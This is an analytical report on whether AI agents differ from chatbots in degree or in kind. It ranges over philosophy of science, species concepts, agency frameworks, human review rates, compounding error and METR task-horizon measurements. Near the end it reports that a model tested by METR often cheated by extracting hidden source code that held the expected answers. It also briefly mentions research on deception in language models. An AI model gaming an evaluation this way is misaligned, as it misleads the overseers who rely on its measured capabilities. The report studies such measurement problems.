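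All these borders are blurred, so Boudry's other reasons must explain why he treats them differently. Scientists rely on philosophical assumptions and good philosophers rely on scientific findings, but no genuine science depends on pseudoscience for support. A mistake about pseudoscience also matters more, because someone who takes a pseudoscience for a science ends up with unfounded beliefs, while someone who classifies a sound argument as philosophy instead of science loses very little.

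### Four tests

Boudry's comparison suggests four questions about any distinction whose cases form a continuum:

- Clustering: do the actual cases gather into groups, or do they spread evenly?
- Prediction: can people use the distinction to predict or explain something that the underlying quantities don't already tell them?
- Decision: does anyone face a choice that depends on it?
- Jump: did its defenders claim that there is a jump, so that showing continuity refutes them?

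There is a reason to keep a distinction if its cases form clusters, if it has predictive value, or if a decision depends on it. If none of these holds and the cases turn out to be continuous, little is lost by dropping the distinction. Continuity does not directly contradict any of these three reasons, but it does directly contradict a claim that there is a jump between the cases.

In *The Demarcation Problem*, a reply to Laudan, Pigliucci plots fields by how much evidence supports them and how well developed their theory is. Particle physics and evolutionary biology are high on both, while astrology and the denial that HIV causes AIDS are low on both. String theory has sophisticated mathematics but no new evidence, and the search for extraterrestrial intelligence falls between the main groups. Such a plot can have obvious clusters even with points between them. However, Pigliucci placed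 the fields by judgement and admits that proper measures would have to be developed, so his plot shows what clustering would look like but is weak evidence that the fields do cluster.

Judging whether systems cluster also requires a fair sample. The row of eleven systems in the bicycle shop is no evidence against clusters, because it has exactly one system at each position. Anyone could pick out one building of each height from one storey to eleven, even in a town where almost every building is a cottage or a tower block.

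In Boudry's case, the underlying quantity for the prediction test is the strength of the evidence. Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Science and Pseudo-Science* argues that just calling creationism wrong would erase a difference, because pseudoscience comes with strategies that protect it against counterevidence. Cold fusion is an example. In 1989 the chemists Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons announced that they had produced nuclear fusion at room temperature, and other laboratories failed to reproduce it. Pigliucci describes cold fusion as a legitimate claim that turned into pseudoscience among a few people who refused to give it up. Those people have the same evidence as everyone else, but an observer can predict that they will explain away the next failed experiment.

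Laudan objected that this confuses a doctrine with the people who defend it. Boudry answers that the two often can't be separated. Some parapsychologists hold, as part of their theory, that inquisitive observers disturb psychic phenomena, so they can use the theory itself to excuse a failed experiment.

Laudan also considered the suggestion that theories are scientific to different degrees. He replied that one theory can be more testable than another without being any more worthy of belief. Similarly, when people replace a distinction with a scale, the scale may not measure what they care about.

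The decision test is the easiest to abuse, because people can attach a decision to any label. Bárdos and Tuboly (2025), in *Science, Pseudoscience, and the Demarcation Problem*, list choices that depend on the word "pseudoscience", such as what schools teach, which treatments hospitals allow and which research gets money. German social insurance, for example, partly covers homeopathy, while Hungarian insurance does not. But Bárdos and Tuboly add that scientists often call others pseudoscientific to gain standing and resources. A distinction should therefore pass the test only if a decision would go worse without it. An insurer may need to know only whether a treatment works, as Laudan would say. A funding agency considering another cold fusion experiment also needs to know whether the applicants would accept a negative result.

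### How species lost their essences

Biology has a clear example of a distinction that gradualness undermined. Many people long thought that each species had a fixed essence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Species* explains that such an essence is a feature that all and only the members of a species share, and that is responsible for their typical traits. In the version common before Darwin, God had created each species with an eternal essence.

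Essentialism about species requires a strict boundary between one species and the next, because it holds that an animal either has a species' essence or lacks it. David Hull argued in 1965 that there is no such boundary, because in all but a few cases new species form through a long, gradual process with no principled place to draw a precise line. Showing continuity was a fair objection here because the essentialists' view depended on a boundary.

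Gradualness was not the only argument against species essences. A mutation can remove a trait from some later member of a species, and separate species can evolve the same trait, as primates and pandas did with opposable thumbs. Elliott Sober raised an objection that doesn't depend on boundaries. Essentialists explained variation within a species as interference that kept some members from developing according to their essence. Geneticists explain it by the frequencies of genes and the forces that change them, which leaves nothing for an essence to explain. Essences therefore also fail the prediction test, one of the four tests.

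Louis Agassiz, a Harvard naturalist who opposed Darwin, thought that species could not exist without essences. He asked how species could vary if, as he took Darwin's supporters to believe, they did not exist. Darwin, in a letter *To Asa Gray* of 11 August 1860, called this an absurd "logical quibble" and added, "As if anyone doubted their temporary existence." Agassiz had assumed that species had to be permanent to exist.

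Darwin had given him some excuse by predicting, in the text of *On the Origin of Species* at Darwin Online, that naturalists would have to treat species as some already treated genera (the larger groups that contain species), as "merely artificial combinations made for convenience". But in the same passage, which the Darwin Correspondence Project quotes, Darwin expected naturalists to pay more attention to how much two forms actually differ. He also wrote that the only difference between species and well-marked varieties is that intermediate forms still connect the varieties, while those that once connected the species are gone. A history without any jump can therefore leave wide gaps between the animals alive today, and the clustering test checks for those gaps.

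Most biologists now think of a species as a lineage. An animal belongs to it by descent rather than resemblance, as a child belongs to a family. Some philosophers instead describe a species as a cluster of traits that interbreeding and a shared environment hold together. No trait is essential to being a dog, but someone who knows only that Lizzy is a dog can predict that Lizzy has four legs and will probably be right. Lawmakers also still write environmental laws in terms of species. So the word remains useful for prediction and decisions, even though biologists have proposed more than twenty definitions and still disagree.

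### Two contrasts from AI

Companies sell some AI products as "assistants" and others as "agents". These labels do badly on all four tests. Microsoft's Copilot goes by both names, so they don't pick out separate clusters. The shop's owner can change a product's behavior a lot without changing its name, by letting it run routine commands without asking. Once the owner knows which tools a product has, what it may do without asking and how long it runs, the name adds almost no information. An owner who chose by the name alone could easily give a bank password to the wrong product. If a seller advertises this year's agent as a wholly new kind of thing, showing that it is last year's assistant with one more permission refutes the advertisement.

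It is right to drop the distinction between the names "agent" and "chatbot" here, though as much because sellers use them inconsistently as because of any continuum. Dropping the names doesn't affect the question of whether a system sends the email itself or leaves that to a person.

The contrast between "a person reviews every act" and "no one does" also has a continuum in the middle, since a person can review any share of the acts. Suppose that a mistake in the software puts the wrong late fee into all forty of the shop's reminders. The owner notices the mistake in the first reminder they read before it goes out, and stops the rest. Let q be the chance that the owner skips any given reminder. Reminder number k goes out only if the owner has skipped all of the first k, which has a probability of qᵏ. The expected number of wrong reminders is therefore

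q + q² + q³ + … + q⁴⁰

If the owner reads every reminder, none goes out. If they read one in ten at random, about nine go out on average, and if they read one in a hundred, about 33 do. If they read none, all forty go out. The number sent rises smoothly as the owner reads fewer, so for this batch we can predict the damage from the share they read, without the two-way contrast.

It does add something in two other situations. The first is when the system keeps sending reminders indefinitely. The sum then approaches q/(1 − q), which is nine for an owner who reads one in ten and 99 for an owner who reads one in a hundred, but it grows without limit for an owner who reads none. So any steady review, however infrequent, differs in kind from no review. The second is a single disastrous act, such as paying the shop's entire balance to a stranger. An owner who checks every payment will see that one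 before it leaves, but an owner who checks one in ten will miss it nine times out of ten and may not be able to recover the money later.

This contrast therefore passes both the prediction test and the decision test, because an owner can accept occasional checks for reminders but insist on approving every large payment. It may well fail the clustering test, since products exist at many points in between. But people can use the contrast without claiming that there is a sharp jump, so the intermediate products don't refute it.

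The calculation assumes that the owner reads what they approve. If an owner clicks "yes" forty times without looking, the record will show that every act was reviewed, but the results will be the same as if none had been. Hansson's distinction between defining and diagnosing applies here. Most people know what a bacterial disease is, but even a specialist can find it hard to tell whether a particular patient has one. Similarly, "a person reviews every act" is easy to define, but finding out whether it is true of a particular shop may require watching the owner at work.

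### Is a useful distinction a real one?

A sceptic could accept these results but object that they show only what is useful to people. Alphabetical order and tax bands are useful, but neither reflects a division in nature. The difference between full review and no review, or between chatbots and agents, may be the same sort of convenience.

Philosophers of biology have had this argument about species. John Dupré accepts many ways of dividing organisms into species, including some based on what matters to cooks. Critics of such pluralism complained that it would allow any classification at all. The pluralists replied that a concept of species must be justified, for instance by resting on assumptions that evidence could refute. One widely used concept defines a species by interbreeding and assumes that only interbreeding produces stable lineages, which is an assumption biologists can test.

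The same reply works against the sceptic. Someone who knows that Lizzy is a dog can predict that she has legs, eyes and many other features they haven't checked, whereas alphabetical order helps people find a name in a list but lets them learn nothing else about the person. Whether such predictions come true doesn't depend on what anyone finds convenient, so a grouping that keeps producing good ones must succeed partly because of how the world is. Passing the decision test alone doesn't show this, because a government can make a great deal depend on a tax band. The contrast between full review and none has better support, because the number of wrong reminders that reach customers doesn't depend on what anyone calls the arrangement.

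A drawback of this reply is that several groupings of the same things can be real in this sense. Biologists who define species by interbreeding may divide organisms differently from those who define them by ecological role, and the interbreeding definition leaves out organisms that reproduce asexually, which are the majority. A cook's categories may be excellent for predicting how ingredients behave in a pan but useless for tracing their ancestry. Similarly, a fraud investigator might group AI systems by whether they can spend money, while an engineer planning a data centre might group them by how long they run.

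## Is there a single scale that runs from chatbot to agent?

For two things to differ only in degree, one must have more of something than the other. People who say that agents differ from chatbots only in degree usually have something like autonomy in mind, but they rarely say what they would measure. If being an agent depended on a single quantity, we could compare any two systems and find that one had more of it or that both had the same amount.

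### Four dimensions and three systems

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, find four properties behind the definitions that AI researchers use:

- autonomy, or how far a system can act without outside direction or control;
- efficacy, or how much it can affect its surroundings, and how much those surroundings matter to people;
- goal complexity, or how well it can break a goal into parts and balance them against each other;
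- generality, or how wide a range of tasks it can do.

They grade each property from 0 to 5. These are their grades for three systems:

| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-3.5, chat only | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo self-driving car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

One system clearly ranks above another if it scores at least as high on every property and higher on at least one. By this rule, Claude with tools ranks above ChatGPT. The car beats both language models on autonomy and efficacy, but both beat it on generality because it can only drive, so it ranks neither above nor below either of them. Mathematicians call this a partial order because it leaves some pairs unranked.

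Adding up the grades gives totals of 10 for ChatGPT, 13 for Claude and 14 for the car, but this ranking assumes that a point of generality counts as much as a point of autonomy. If generality counts w times as much as each of the others, the totals are 7 + 3w for ChatGPT, 10 + 3w for Claude and 12 + 2w for the car. The car comes first only while w is below 2, and ChatGPT also overtakes it once w is above 5. The grades are also just ordered labels, so a move from 2 to 3 may be a large change on one scale and a small one on another.

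Even among systems built on language models, leaving self-driving cars aside, agents don't always have more of every property than chatbots. An agent that could only chase the bicycle shop's late payments would probably beat ChatGPT on autonomy and efficacy but lose on generality. Claude 3.5 does have more of each property than ChatGPT, but it was a newer model as well as one with tools, and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel attribute its higher goal complexity to its stronger reasoning.

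A better reply is that agents differ from chatbots by degree on several scales instead of one. This position is coherent, and the failure to rank the three systems doesn't refute it, but the efficacy scale causes trouble for it. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel base a system's efficacy on the size of its impact and the type of environment it acts in. The environment can be simulated, like a board game on a computer; mediated, where people have to interpret the output and act on it before it has an effect; or physical, with no person in between. A system with a small impact in a physical environment scores 3, and so does one with a medium impact in a mediated environment, so a weak robot and a persuasive chatbot could get the same score.

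Kasirzadeh and Gabriel offer the scale as a rough guide to risk and say its weightings may need adjusting. It may work well enough for that purpose. But it combines an amount, the size of the impact, with a yes-or-no question, whether a person has to act on the output. An email that software sends by itself fits none of the three environments well, because nobody has to act before it arrives and it isn't a physical object.

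### Is agency a quantity at all?

In *Agents without Agency* (2025), Timaite and Castelle draw on sociology and anthropology to object to measuring how much agency a system has. They call this mistake commensuration, which Espeland and Stevens described in 1998 as turning "qualities into quantities, difference into magnitude". A school would do this if it averaged a pupil's marks for drawing and arithmetic and called the result talent. Timaite and Castelle think AI researchers do it to agency, for example with the term "agenticness", which the OpenAI group introduced in 2023. They also criticise Kasirzadeh and Gabriel for adopting AI researchers' definitions uncritically.

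On their view, agency is something people attribute to one another, not a property of an individual system, and the attribution brings accountability. Others can praise or blame an agent, ask it for reasons, and hold it to duties or grant it rights. Timaite and Castelle checked six definitions of agents from the 1990s for these elements. All six included some control over behaviour and some ability to shape it for a purpose. Only one, by Cristiano Castelfranchi, included obligation, and none included entitlement or being open to praise and blame.

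Under a proposal called the social licensing of agency, researchers would study when people begin to treat a system as answerable, and regulators would decide which systems to license for which activities. California has already done something similar with self-driving cars, granting permission to operate within limits and later revoking it. The proposal is partly a response to the worry that companies will sell "agents" and then blame the agents for whatever goes wrong.

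The objection is strong against a total score. If a salesman told the shop's owner that a product was 80 per cent agent, the owner wouldn't know whether it could pay a supplier. The objection is weaker against separate measurements, because the number of hours a program runs without supervision can be measured regardless of what anyone thinks about agency.

The proposal to replace measurement with attribution also has a drawback, because the same system can then be an agent for one person and not for another. Timaite and Castelle accept this. They say that language models are agents only for the researchers who study deception in them, because those researchers already treat the models as accountable. That may be a good account of blame, but if the software sends a customer a reminder, the reminder arrives whether the customer blames the software, the shop or the developer. How people assign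 responsibility for an act is a separate question from what physically caused it, and the contrast between chatbots and agents that this report began with concerns the physical cause.

### A minimum with a scale above it

Several authors have tried to keep both the line and the scale by setting a minimum that a system must meet to be an agent, then grading the systems that meet it.

Bent (2025), in *The Term ‘Agent’ Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition*, sets three requirements. An agent must change its surroundings in a lasting and measurable way, pursue goals through multi-step plans that adapt to circumstances, and keep track of the state of its surroundings from one interaction to the next. Simple chatbots meet none of these requirements. Bent grades systems that meet all three as threshold, intermediate or advanced on five dimensions: interaction with the environment,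 goals, learning, autonomy and temporal coherence (keeping a consistent memory over time).

An ordinary robot vacuum cleaner passes the test for being an agent. It gets the middle grade for autonomy and temporal coherence, because it stores maps and finds its way back to the charger, and the lowest grade for the rest. A chatbot that can explain contract law fails the same test, which seems odd only if "agent" is supposed to imply intelligence.

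*Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) also collects ways of measuring the five dimensions. One measure of navigation gives more credit for reaching a goal by a shorter route. A measure of tool use awards one point for the best use of a tool, subtracts one for misuse and subtracts half a point for overlooking a better tool. Nobody has a rate for converting one score into the other, which is further evidence against a single quantity.

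Bent's minimum is vague because it requires an agent's changes to be meaningful and persistent, and neither word has a sharp boundary. Bent also treats language models with access to tools as an edge case that depends on how developers build each system. Many of today's chat assistants have tools, so the minimum settles the easy cases but leaves open many of the disputed ones.

Dias Ferreira (2026), in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, draws the line more precisely. An agent needs five elements:

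- lasting commitments;
- perception of its situation;
- appraisal of significance, or weighing how much something matters;
- a choice of behaviour within constraints;
- feedback that leads it to revise what it does.

Each of the five elements scores 0, ½ or 1, and a system that scores 0 on any of them does not count as an agent, however capable it is. Above that minimum, agency is a matter of degree and depends on how fully the system has these five elements and four others, which concern whether, when and how it acts, and what record it leaves.

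A stateless chatbot, which keeps nothing from one conversation to the next, fails to qualify as an agent only because it scores zero for appraisal. It can refuse a harmful request or ask what the user meant, but it judges only the text in front of it. An assistant with memory and tools scores ½ for appraisal because it also weighs what it remembers and what a tool would do. Its other eight scores are the same as the chatbot's, so the average over the nine elements rises only from 33 to 39 per cent, but that is enough to make it an agent. A coding agent averages 56 per cent, a much bigger rise, but stays in the same category as the assistant. On this theory, then, a small change in the score can matter more for classification than a large one.

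Dias Ferreira reports no experiments, and the result for chatbots depends on requiring appraisal to draw on something besides the current input. Anyone who scored the chatbot ½ for appraisal would have to call it an agent, which is why Dias Ferreira recommends flagging such cases. The line between agents and other programs also doesn't match the difference between sending an email and only drafting it. Scheduled automation rules fall below the minimum, so a program that emails every late customer on the first of the month is not an agent, even if nobody checks the emails. An assistant that remembers and considers each customer's history might be one, even if the owner sends everything it writes.

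Other authors set the minimum much higher. In *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*, van Lier (2024) concluded that the language models of the time were not yet agents, but thought that adding memory, planning and laboratory tools might make them so. *Transforming Agency* (2024) requires, among other things, that a system would decay if it did not act to keep itself going. ChatGPT fails this test, and a coding agent presumably does too. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) defines agency as behaviour driven by the system's own objective. According to that paper, no known experiment on deceptive behaviour has established this for a language model. These may be good accounts of agency in a deeper sense, but the shop's owner can't use a minimum that puts chatbots and coding agents on the same side to decide which of them needs closer watching.

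### Would it act differently if its actions had other effects?

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would change its policy, meaning its rule for choosing actions, if its actions affected the world differently. This test involves neither grades nor a list of features. A rock that happens to fit a pipe may block the water perfectly, but it is not an agent because it wouldn't adapt to a wider pipe.

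Their main example is a mouse on the middle one of three squares. It can go left or right, but the floor is icy. With probability p it ends up where it meant to go, and otherwise it slips to the opposite side. There is cheese on the right with probability q, and otherwise on the left. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is

pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)

With p at 0.75 and q at 0.9, choosing right gives 0.7 and choosing left gives 0.3. If the ice changes so that p is 0.25, these values swap. A mouse that learns about the change will start choosing left. A clockwork mouse that always turns right would have behaved identically on the original ice, but it would keep turning right after the change, so the test separates the two.

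A system either would change its policy or would not, but the answer depends on what counts as the system. If someone converts a heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat carries on as before and fails the test. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known, so the thermostat passes when Kenton and colleagues include the process that created it. They also say that when a program learns by trial and error, the training process is an agent but the finished program generally isn't, because it no longer adapts.

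The answer also depends on how the investigator describes the situation. The investigator must list the variables and separate events, such as where the mouse ends up, from the mechanisms behind them, such as how slippery the ice is. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of variables affects what counts as a decision, and that the level of detail may affect whether the method finds an agent at all. The researcher Ryan Carey commented on the paper's Alignment Forum summary (zac_kenton, 2022) that the definition works well when variables divide neatly into events and mechanisms. The definition draws a sharp line once someone has made these choices, but it doesn't specify how to make them.

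The paper appeared a few months before ChatGPT, so applying it to chat models takes some extrapolation. A finished chat model resembles the finished program, because its internal settings stay fixed while people use it. If customers started to pay faster after blunt reminders, the model would keep recommending gentle ones. On this reading, the model is not an agent unless one includes its training, when developers adjust it based on how good its answers are.

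But if the owner tells the model that blunt reminders now work better, it may well recommend them. That could be a new policy or the same policy responding to a new input. Kenton and colleagues point out that one can tell a human about such a change in ordinary language, and they count humans as agents because humans then adapt. If we can also tell a model about the change, a chatbot can count as an agent too.

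An AI agent built on the same model has the same fixed settings, so, like the chatbot, it fails the test on the first reading and can pass on the second. The test therefore doesn't separate chatbots from agents. They do differ in how they get information about the results of their actions. A chatbot depends on the user to report them. If an agent writes a program that crashes, the scaffold puts the error message into the model's next input, and the model can try something else without anyone explaining what went wrong.

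### A sensor and a switch

*Theoretical and Methodological Framework for Studying Texts Produced by Large Language Models* (2024) treats this connection to the world as the main criterion for agency. It counts even a thermostat as a simple agent, because a thermostat has a temperature sensor and a switch. A language model on its own has neither, and a person usually connects it to the world. Other systems connect through what the paper calls "humanless interfaces".

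A good way to examine the eleven systems in the shop is to check each one for sensors and switches. Some steps along the row give a system more of what it already had, while others give it a causal role it lacked.

| Step | What changes | More, or a new role? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | The model's output can start a web search, and the results enter its next input | New role |
| 1 to 2 | The owner's files become another source | More |
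| 2 to 3 | It can run a program and correct it | New role, but confined to an isolated space |
| 3 to 4 | It drafts an email | Almost nothing, since plain chat could write the same text |
| 4 to 5 | The software sends the email | New role |
| 5 to 6 | One approval covers forty emails | More, if the owner reads them all first |
| 6 to 7 | Some actions need no approval | New role |
| 7 to 8 | It works for longer | More |
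| 8 to 9 | An event can start a job without a request | New role |
| 9 to 10 | Many copies assign work and pay suppliers | More copies, and at least two new roles |

The word "sending" tends to cover two changes. The first is that the software carries out the act, which happens at number 5. The second is that the act no longer waits for a person's decision, which happens at number 7, or at number 6 if the owner says "yes" before the emails exist. Suppose a reminder states the wrong amount and the owner has gone on holiday without approving anything. Numbers 4 and 5 won't send it, but number 7 will if it treats sending reminders as routine. An owner who is tired of copying and pasting will care about the first change, and one who is afraid of mistakes will care more about the second.

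At number 7, it also matters whether the developer listed the risky actions in advance or the model classifies actions as it runs. If the model classifies them, its own output determines whether anyone looks at the next action, which was not true of any earlier system in the row.

A new role can still be a minor change. For example, the step to number 9 is minor if the software only follows a rule such as "write to anyone who is thirty days late". Working for ten hours instead of ten minutes adds no new role, but it gives an undetected mistake far more time to spread.

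Roles can also have borderline cases. A variant of number 5 might send each reminder after a delay unless the owner cancels it. If the owner does nothing, the original version sends no email and the variant sends every one, which is a difference in kind. But whether the owner still has a real say depends on the length of the delay. A week is long enough and a second is too short, with no exact cutoff between them.

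A developer could also split the last step in the row into smaller ones by raising the software's spending limit from nothing to a thousand pounds, one pound at a time. The increases are all the same size, but only the first takes the software from being unable to pay anyone to being able to.

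## Can small improvements add up to a large difference in what a system can do?

In the bicycle shop, the only change from number 7 to number 8 is that the software can work for longer. Whether the owner can leave it alone with a year of accounts depends on how often it makes mistakes, and a slightly more reliable model may complete a job that the previous one nearly always got wrong.

### A hundred steps in a row

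Suppose that reconciling the accounts takes n steps and that the software gets each step right with probability p. Suppose also that the steps are independent, so a success at one makes a success at the next neither more nor less likely, and that a single mistake spoils the result. The chance of getting the first two steps right is then p × p, the chance of getting three right is p³, and for the whole job it is

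P(success) = pⁿ

On a job of 100 steps, a model that is 99 per cent reliable at each step succeeds 37 per cent of the time, and one that is 99.9 per cent reliable succeeds 90 per cent of the time. Success and failure are equally likely when pⁿ = ½, where p is the reliability at each step and n is the number of steps. The first model reaches that point at about 69 steps and the second at about 693.

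| Reliability per step | Success on 10 steps | On 100 steps | On 1,000 steps | Length with even odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 0.003% | almost never | 7 steps |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% | 69 steps |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% | 693 steps |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 6,931 steps |

Going from 99 to 99.9 per cent removes nine mistakes out of ten, so someone could fairly call it a large improvement. But developers could get there by steps that are small on any measure. If each new version makes 5 per cent fewer mistakes than the last, 45 versions cut the error rate tenfold. The owner would hardly notice any one of these versions, since none raises success on the 100-step job by as much as two percentage points, but together they raise it from 37 to 90 per cent.

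The formula assumes that the software never fixes a mistake. If it instead detects and fixes a share c of its errors before they do any harm, the chance that a step leaves a lasting error falls from 1 − p to (1 − p)(1 − c). A model that is 99 per cent reliable and fixes nine errors out of ten therefore does as well as one that is 99.9 per cent reliable and fixes none. Checking can also introduce errors. If the same model spoils one correct step in a thousand while looking for errors, the task length at which it has even odds of success drops from about 693 steps to about 350. Some errors, such as a payment to a stranger, may also be impossible to fix, however quickly the software detects them.

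Errors can also make further errors more likely. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), Sinha, Arun and colleagues gave language models a long but very simple task. Each model received a list of words with a number for each, and at every turn it had to look up a few words and add their numbers to a running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge, so a failure could only come from carrying out the steps badly. Larger models kept the total correct for many more turns than smaller ones, even when both were almost perfect on a single turn.

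Accuracy per step also fell as the task went on. Sinha and colleagues tested why by inserting wrong answers into the record of earlier turns, and the models then made more mistakes. Larger models still had this problem, but letting models reason before each answer largely fixed it. With reasoning, GPT-5 could carry out more than 1,000 steps in a single turn. The experiment shows that the steps of a real task need not be independent, and that pⁿ overestimates the chance of success for a model whose mistakes lead to more mistakes.

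### When each task starts another

The curve of pⁿ can be very steep, but there is no value of p at which its behavior changes in kind. Some processes do have such a threshold. At number 10 in the shop, copies of the software assign each other work. Suppose each task leads, on average, to r further tasks. A query about an invoice might start a search for the order, which might start an email to the supplier. How many tasks will one request produce in total?

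Call the expected total T. It consists of the original task plus r further tasks, each of which can be expected to produce a total of T itself, so T = 1 + rT. Solving this gives

T = 1 / (1 − r)

The total is 10 at r = 0.9 and 100 at r = 0.99. When r is 1 or more, there is no finite total, because each round of work is expected to lead to at least as much work in the next.

Equal increases in r have very different effects. Raising r from 0.90 to 0.91 adds about one task to the expected total, while raising it from 0.98 to 0.99 adds fifty. The threshold is easier to see after a hundred rounds, when the system has carried out an average of about 10 tasks if r is 0.9, 101 if r is 1, and more than 150,000 if r is 1.1.

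These averages can mislead near the threshold. At r = 1, a chain of tasks will almost certainly end eventually, unless every task starts exactly one other. The average is infinite only because a few chains become enormous. An owner who watched a dozen requests finish quickly could easily conclude that the system was safe to leave running. A spending limit would stop the largest chains, but the threshold would still matter, because below it most requests finish on their own and well above it many run until they reach the limit.

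### How long a task can agents finish?

Real work doesn't come in equal steps, so METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures a task's length by the time it takes a skilled person. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR pays professionals to attempt over a hundred tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. Where it lacks reliable times, it uses estimates. It then runs an agent about six times on each task and fits a curve that shows how the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The 50 per cent time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives the agent a 50 per cent chance of success. A two-hour horizon indicates the difficulty of the task, measured in human time, and an agent that succeeds usually takes much less than two hours.

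In METR's first study, in March 2025, the best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a horizon of 59 minutes, measured by how long the tasks take a person. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in early 2026, according to Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). METR published its newest results in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months, compared with every seven months in the first study.

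The philosopher Toby Ord noticed that these curves look much like pⁿ. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), he proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing during each minute of work, counted in the minutes a person would need. On this model, each agent has a half-life equal to its 50 per cent horizon, and doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. For example, an agent with a 50 per cent chance of completing a one-hour task has a 25 per cent chance of completing a two-hour task.

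On this model, a 50 per cent horizon of 59 minutes corresponds to a reliability of 98.8 per cent per minute, and a horizon of 40 hours to 99.97 per cent. If GPT-6 Astra's horizon is a 40-hour week, a gain of little more than one percentage point in per-minute reliability separates a system that completes an hour's work half the time from one that completes a week's. The comparison is rough because METR has changed its tasks since 2025, but it shows that a small gain in reliability can greatly lengthen the tasks a system can complete.

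The model also predicts how much shorter tasks must be for a higher chance of success. The horizon for 80 per cent success should be ln(0.8)/ln(0.5) times the 50 per cent horizon, or about a third of it, and the horizon for 99 per cent should be about a seventieth. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80 per cent horizon was 15 minutes, about a quarter of its 50 per cent horizon of 59 minutes, which Ord considered close enough given the noise in the data. METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), reports that models' 80 per cent horizons are four to six times shorter than their 50 per cent horizons. That gap is wider than a constant failure rate would produce.

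### Does the risk of failure change during a task?

In 2026 Ord changed his mind and concluded that agents' failure rates fall as a task goes on, so an agent that has got through the first hour without failing is less likely to fail in the second. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, replies that METR's curve cannot show this, because some tasks are harder than others of the same length.

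Suppose an agent has a 1 per cent chance of failing in each minute on half of its tasks and a 10 per cent chance on the other half, and that these rates never change. It will succeed on 63 per cent of ten-minute tasks. If every task had the same constant failure rate, it would then succeed on 39 per cent of twenty-minute tasks (the square of the ten-minute rate). It will actually succeed on 47 per cent, because most of its successes at that length come from the easier half. To someone who sees only the combined results, the agent seems to become more dependable as it works.

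Tasks of the same length differ a lot in difficulty. METR found that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Zhao uses such repeated runs to separate differences between tasks from changes in the failure rate during a task. Under assumptions that the data cannot confirm, Zhao found no clear evidence that any model's failure rate falls during a task. For five leading models in METR's older data, the evidence favoured either a rate that rises or only a loose connection between a task's difficulty and the time it takes humans. In the newer data, the answer depends on how METR obtained the human times.

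Researchers can avoid the problem by making the same task longer, as Sinha and colleagues did. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) compared three shapes of decline in 10,664 runs. Constant decay (pⁿ) fitted best in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. In the other eight, success stayed high up to a critical length and then dropped sharply. So a constant failure rate is a good first guess, but owners who test software on short jobs can't rely on that guess to show where such a drop will come.

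How the failure rate changes during a task also determines how much an improvement helps. Suppose that the accumulated risk of failure grows in proportion to tᵏ, where t is the length of the task. The failure rate is constant if k is 1, falls during the task if k is below 1, and rises if k is above 1. If developers cut the rate at every moment to a tenth of its previous value, the 50 per cent horizon grows by a factor of 10 to the power 1/k. That is tenfold if k is 1, about 46-fold if k is 0.6 (the lowest value that a study quoted by Zhao fitted to leading models), and only about threefold if k is 2. Someone who assumes the wrong value of k could therefore misjudge the gain by a factor of more than ten.

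### How far can anyone trust the numbers?

The horizons are much less certain than they look as single figures. As Cotra notes, the 95 per cent interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. It was this wide partly because METR had few very long tasks. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol and found that the model often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that gave the expected answer. The horizon was 11.3 hours if METR counted the cheating runs as failures, 71 hours if it excluded them, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR did not consider any of the three a robust measurement.

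The trend is more reliable than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the horizons in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowing for errors in the human times. A systematic error in those times could make every horizon 2.3 times longer or shorter, but the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor does not change the doubling time.

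However, equal multiples on METR's chart are not equally hard to achieve. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that two-minute and thirty-minute tasks are almost equally difficult for AI, but that difficulty rises steadily with length beyond thirty minutes. Extending an AI's time horizon from three minutes to thirty is therefore much easier than extending it from thirty minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. A burst of progress on the chart may partly reflect a range of task lengths over which difficulty barely increases.

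METR's tasks also have answers that a computer can check, unlike much everyday work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared METR's tasks with records of real work at OpenAI, taken from its *Research acceleration* (2026), and at Google. Naam put the 80 per cent horizon at about 16 minutes for OpenAI and nine for Google. Estimates extrapolated from METR's chart were 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. Those estimates rely on a conversion from a different index of capability, which may account for some of the gap.

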